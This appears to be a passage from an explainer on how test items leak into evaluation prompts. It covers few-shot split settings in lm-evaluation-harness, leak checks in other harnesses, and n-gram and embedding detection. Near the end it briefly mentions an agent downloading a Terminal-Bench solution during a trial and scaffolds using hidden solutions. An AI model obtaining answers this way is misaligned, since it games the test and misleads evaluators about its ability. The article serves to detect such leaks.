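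Prompts are harder to survey than training data in one respect, because they vary with the evaluator, the benchmark and sometimes the individual question. A single collection of training text affects all of a model's benchmark results, so researchers with access to it can check many benchmarks at once. An evaluation harness may also build prompts during the run and save only the scores. To estimate how often prompts contain test items, researchers would need saved prompts from a broad sample of evaluations, including those where nobody suspects a problem.

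The known cases come from projects that left evidence. The MIT students had a file listing the demonstrations for each test question, as well as the code that used them. The TAU-bench demonstration file was in a public repository, and Kapoor and colleagues had saved complete logs of their runs. The Terminal-Bench operators could describe what an agent downloaded and where it put the solution. If a company publishes only a final score, outsiders can't check its prompts in these ways.

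The known cases come from projects that someone could investigate, so they don't show that open projects leak more often. Open projects may even leak less, if their developers expect others to read the code.

Leaks that raise scores only slightly are probably also under-represented among the known cases, because they are harder to notice. A score of 100% on a test with unanswerable questions is suspicious, but a rise from 60% to 62% looks like ordinary progress. The team found the TAU-bench leak only because they were already reading their logs.

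Kapoor and colleagues have published encrypted logs of all 21,730 of their agent runs, with instructions for decrypting them. Other researchers can check the prompts in these logs for test items, but the runs cover only nine benchmarks chosen for one leaderboard, so the results would be little evidence of how common contamination is in other evaluations.

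## How do evaluation harnesses try to prevent it?

Harnesses mainly prevent contamination by taking demonstrations from items they do not score. When there are no spare items, some harnesses exclude the item being tested from its own demonstrations, but a small mistake in the settings can turn this exclusion off. The exclusion also doesn't catch reworded copies of the item. Evaluators who want to be sure have to compare the demonstrations with the test set and read the finished prompts.

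### Reserving items for demonstrations

A benchmark's makers can set some items aside to serve only as demonstrations. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, comes with a standard set of demonstrations in a fixed order. If everyone uses these, every model gets the same demonstrations, and none of them is a scored item unless the benchmark has duplicates.

Small benchmarks often have no reserved items. One reason is precision. Holding back $r$ of $N$ items multiplies the standard error of the score by

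$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N-r}}$$

Reserving seven of the 273 Winograd items for prompts would raise the standard error by only about 1%, but reserving 10 tasks from a 50-task agent benchmark would raise it by 12%. Similarity retrieval needs a larger pool, and reserving half the items for it would raise the standard error by 41%.

Precision is therefore a weak reason not to reserve a handful of items as examples. The effort of writing items is probably a stronger one, because experts may need hours to write and check each item, and benchmark makers want to score all of them. Holding back items from a benchmark already in use also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Writing a few new examples avoids both problems, and these can be easier than the test items if they only need to show the answer format.

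### How lm-evaluation-harness chooses demonstrations

In lm-evaluation-harness, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI develops, each benchmark has a configuration file that names the splits to use. According to the harness's *Task Configuration Reference*, the `fewshot_split` setting names the split that supplies demonstrations and is empty by default. The default sampler draws at random from that split. The alternative, `first_n`, takes the first k items, which suits benchmarks with a standard list of examples.

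If a user asks for demonstrations without naming a split or supplying examples, lm-evaluation-harness looks for a training split, then a validation split, then the test split. The code in *Task Class* logs a warning against using the test split, but the run continues.

The code also has a rule for excluding the target. It passes the target to the sampler for comparison with the draws only if the demonstration split has the same name as the test split. This works when both are set to "test", but the rule compares the names in the configuration file, not the splits that the harness ends up using. The table shows four configurations that name no training split and take their demonstrations from the scored items.

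| Splits named in the file | Scored items and demonstration pool | Does the sampler get the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Test: "test"; few-shot: "test" | Test split | Yes |
| Test: "test" | Test split | No |
| Validation: "validation" | Validation split | Yes |
| Validation: "validation"; few-shot: "validation" | Validation split | No |

In the third row, the test and few-shot settings are both empty, so the code treats them as equal and passes on the target. In the last row, the user has named the demonstration split explicitly, so the code compares "validation" with an empty test setting, finds a difference and doesn't pass on the target. It also skips the search for a split, so the user doesn't get the warnings that come with it.

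The last column is inferred from the code and has not been checked with a test run. Anyone using one of these configurations can check what happens by printing some prompts.

Older versions handled the second row differently. When the two names matched, the sampler drew k + 1 items, removed the target if it was among them and kept the first k of the rest. When the names differed, it drew only k items but still removed the target if it was there. Prompts for a benchmark with only a test split would therefore sometimes have one demonstration too few, but they would not include the target's answer.

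In a note in the older source, the developers also asked whether the harness should raise an error if demonstrations come from the split being scored. The current code allows demonstrations from that split.

### A task with one named split

The lm-evaluation-harness guide to new tasks includes an example configuration for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The harness loads only the splits listed in the configuration file, and this one lists only the test split, so the harness does not load GSM8K's training split.

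The example is safe as written because it doesn't ask for demonstrations. Suppose that a user runs it with `--num_fewshot 5`:

1. The few-shot setting is empty, so the harness searches for a pool.
2. The file names no training or validation split, so the harness logs its warning and uses the test split.
3. For each question, the code compares the empty few-shot setting with "test". They differ, so the sampler gets no target to exclude.
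4. The sampler draws five test questions, and the harness puts them into the prompt with their answers.

Every prompt then contains test items. With random draws, about five prompts in the whole run also contain the answer to their own target. Adding the line `fewshot_split: train` fixes both problems, so they come from the configuration rather than a lack of spare data.

### Settings that can undo a correction

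A user might respond to the warning by adding new hand-written demonstrations to the configuration. This works only if the configuration names no few-shot split. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *TaskConfig*, a named split takes precedence over hand-written demonstrations. The harness logs a warning, but the prompts still contain items from the split.

Saved prompts can cause a similar problem. To save time, the harness can store the prompts it has built and reuse them. It identifies a stored set by the task's name, the number of demonstrations, the system instruction and a few other settings, but not by the few-shot split. If a user corrects the split and reruns the same task, the harness can load the old contaminated prompts unless the user rebuilds the stored set. This may now affect more people, because in May EleutherAI (2026) fixed a fault that had made the command-line option for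 storing prompts fail every time.

The setting `should_decontaminate` concerns overlap with the model's training data, so turning it on doesn't check the demonstrations.

The exclusion rule also doesn't apply to the rest of the prompt. The harness can put a task description and a system instruction before the demonstrations, and it doesn't compare either with the test items. The description is a template that can take values from the item being tested, so a carelessly written one could insert the reference answer.

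### Rules in other harnesses

In FlexEval, a harness from the Japanese company SB Intuitions, the *FewShotGenerator* class compares the input of each demonstration it draws with the target's input. If any match, it draws a new set, and after three failed checks it stops the run with an error that reports a data leak.

This check doesn't reliably reveal that a user has chosen the wrong pool. Suppose someone draws five demonstrations at random from the same 50 items they are scoring. A draw contains the target with probability 0.1, so three draws in a row, which would trigger an error, contain it with probability 0.001. Over 50 items, the chance of an error is about 5%. The other 95% of runs finish normally with leave-one-out selection, in which every prompt excludes the target but contains other test items.

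The same check would be much stricter with similarity retrieval. A retriever that always returns the closest match would return the target on every attempt, so the run would stop at the first item.

FlexEval's comparison would reject an identical question at another position in the dataset, whereas the MosaicML function described earlier could still select it. But if the inputs include an identifier, two copies with different identifiers don't match.

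FlexEval turns the check off for a fixed list of hand-written demonstrations, since drawing from it again would give the same demonstrations. This means it doesn't detect when someone has copied the list from the test set.

A prompt can contain demonstrations even when the harness is set to add none. AISBench, another harness, lets users write solved examples directly into a dataset's prompt template. Such a task uses `ZeroRetriever`, which adds no examples, but the model still sees the ones in the template. Someone checking a "zero-shot" result therefore has to read the template as well as the settings.

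### Looking for near-copies

Exact matching fails as soon as one character differs. The usual next step is to look for shared runs of words, called n-grams, where n is the length of the run. If $G_n(x)$ is the set of n-grams in a text $x$, the overlap between a demonstration $d$ and a target $t$ is

$$\text{overlap}_n(d,t) = \frac{|G_n(d) \cap G_n(t)|}{|G_n(t)|}$$

The baker problem from the first section, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50", has 12 words, so it contains eight runs of five consecutive words. The table compares it with four possible demonstrations.

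| Demonstration | Shared five-word runs | Overlap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 8 of 8 | 100% | 22 |
| 7 trays in place of 6 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 34 |
| "Six trays hold a dozen rolls apiece, and the baker sells fifty" | 0 of 8 | 0% | 22 |
| The train problem | 0 of 8 | 0% | 30 |

N-gram overlap detects copied text well, but it is a poor test for leaked answers. The reworded copy gives away the answer, yet it gets the same score as the harmless train problem. The version with a different number scores much higher, although a model that copied its answer would be wrong.

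A larger n produces fewer false alarms, such as matches between questions that share a standard instruction or an introductory passage. But with n = 13, the baker problem is too short to contain any runs, so the check would miss even an exact copy. A check for short questions needs a smaller n or a separate comparison of the whole text.

Embeddings can find copies that share few words. The evaluator calculates the cosine similarity between a demonstration's embedding and that of every test item, as a similarity retriever does. The reworded baker problem should have an embedding close to the original's. In the MATH-Perturb experiment, an embedding search nearly always ranked the right original first.

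But a high cosine similarity shows only that two texts are similar. An embedding model would probably place the two versions of the trophy and suitcase question very close together, despite their opposite answers. The threshold is also hard to set, because a high one misses loose rewordings and a low one flags different problems that share a topic, such as a bakery. When demonstrations are retrieved by similarity, even legitimate ones will have high scores, because the retriever chose them for their similarity to the test item.

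For a fixed file of demonstrations, the evaluator doesn't need a similarity threshold. A computer can quickly do the 10,000 cosine calculations needed to compare five demonstrations with 2,000 test items. A person can then read the three closest matches for each demonstration, 15 pairs in all. When every test item has its own five demonstrations, the prompts contain 10,000 pairs, too many for a person to read. A language model could sort them, but the evaluator would have to check a sample of its judgements.

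### Checking the finished prompts

These rules all act on the pool or the settings, so checking whether they worked together as intended requires reading the finished prompt. In lm-evaluation-harness, `--write_out` prints the prompts for the first few items. The harness's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* suggests combining it with `--limit 5`, which runs only five items, and warns against reporting scores from such short runs.

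Reading a few prompts catches any fault that affects all of them, such as a fixed file of demonstrations taken from the test set, a leaking template or a retriever that returns the target every time. It is much less likely to catch a leak from random draws, at least if the reader looks only for the target. If the harness draws five demonstrations from a 50-item test without excluding the target, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five printed prompts contains its own answer. For a 2,000-item test, the chance is 1.2%.

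A better use of the same printout is to search the test split for the demonstrations in the first prompt. When the pool of demonstrations is the test split, every demonstration is a test item, so this search reveals the fault however large the test is.

The evaluator needs all the prompts to count the affected items. A copy of version 0.4.8 of the harness, uploaded to Hugging Face under the title *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, has a `--log_samples` option that saves every output with its test item. Evaluators may want to check before a long run that the saved records also include the full prompt.

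If nobody saved the prompts, an auditor may still be able to rebuild them. That version uses the same random seed for demonstrations by default, so repeating a run with the same settings and item order should draw the same demonstrations. This makes an audit easier, but repeated runs with default settings also expose the same items each time. *Task Configuration*, a guide for the related harness lmms_eval, recommends sharing the configuration file and the exact code version so that others can reproduce the setup. If the demonstrations come from a fixed file or a retriever, they would also need that file or the retriever's pool.

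An agent's prompt changes as it works, so printing it only at the start can miss leaks. Doing so would have revealed the demonstration file in TAU-bench, but not the solution that an agent downloaded during a Terminal-Bench trial. Finding that kind of leak requires a log of everything the model received, including instruction files and tool output.

Terminal-Bench requires logs for passing trials, so they cover every case where a leaked answer could have produced a pass. They leave out failed trials, where a near-copy may have misled the model, which makes them less useful for estimating the clean score. They are also reliable only if the entrant records them honestly. If a scaffold uses a hidden solution without showing it to the model, the solution won't appear in a record of the model's inputs, and reviewers have to inspect the scaffold's code and files.

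Publishing the logs lets outsiders do these checks, but it also puts test questions and answers online, where developers may collect them for training and agents may find them during later tests. Kapoor and colleagues encrypted their agent logs, which reduces this risk as long as people don't post the decrypted text.
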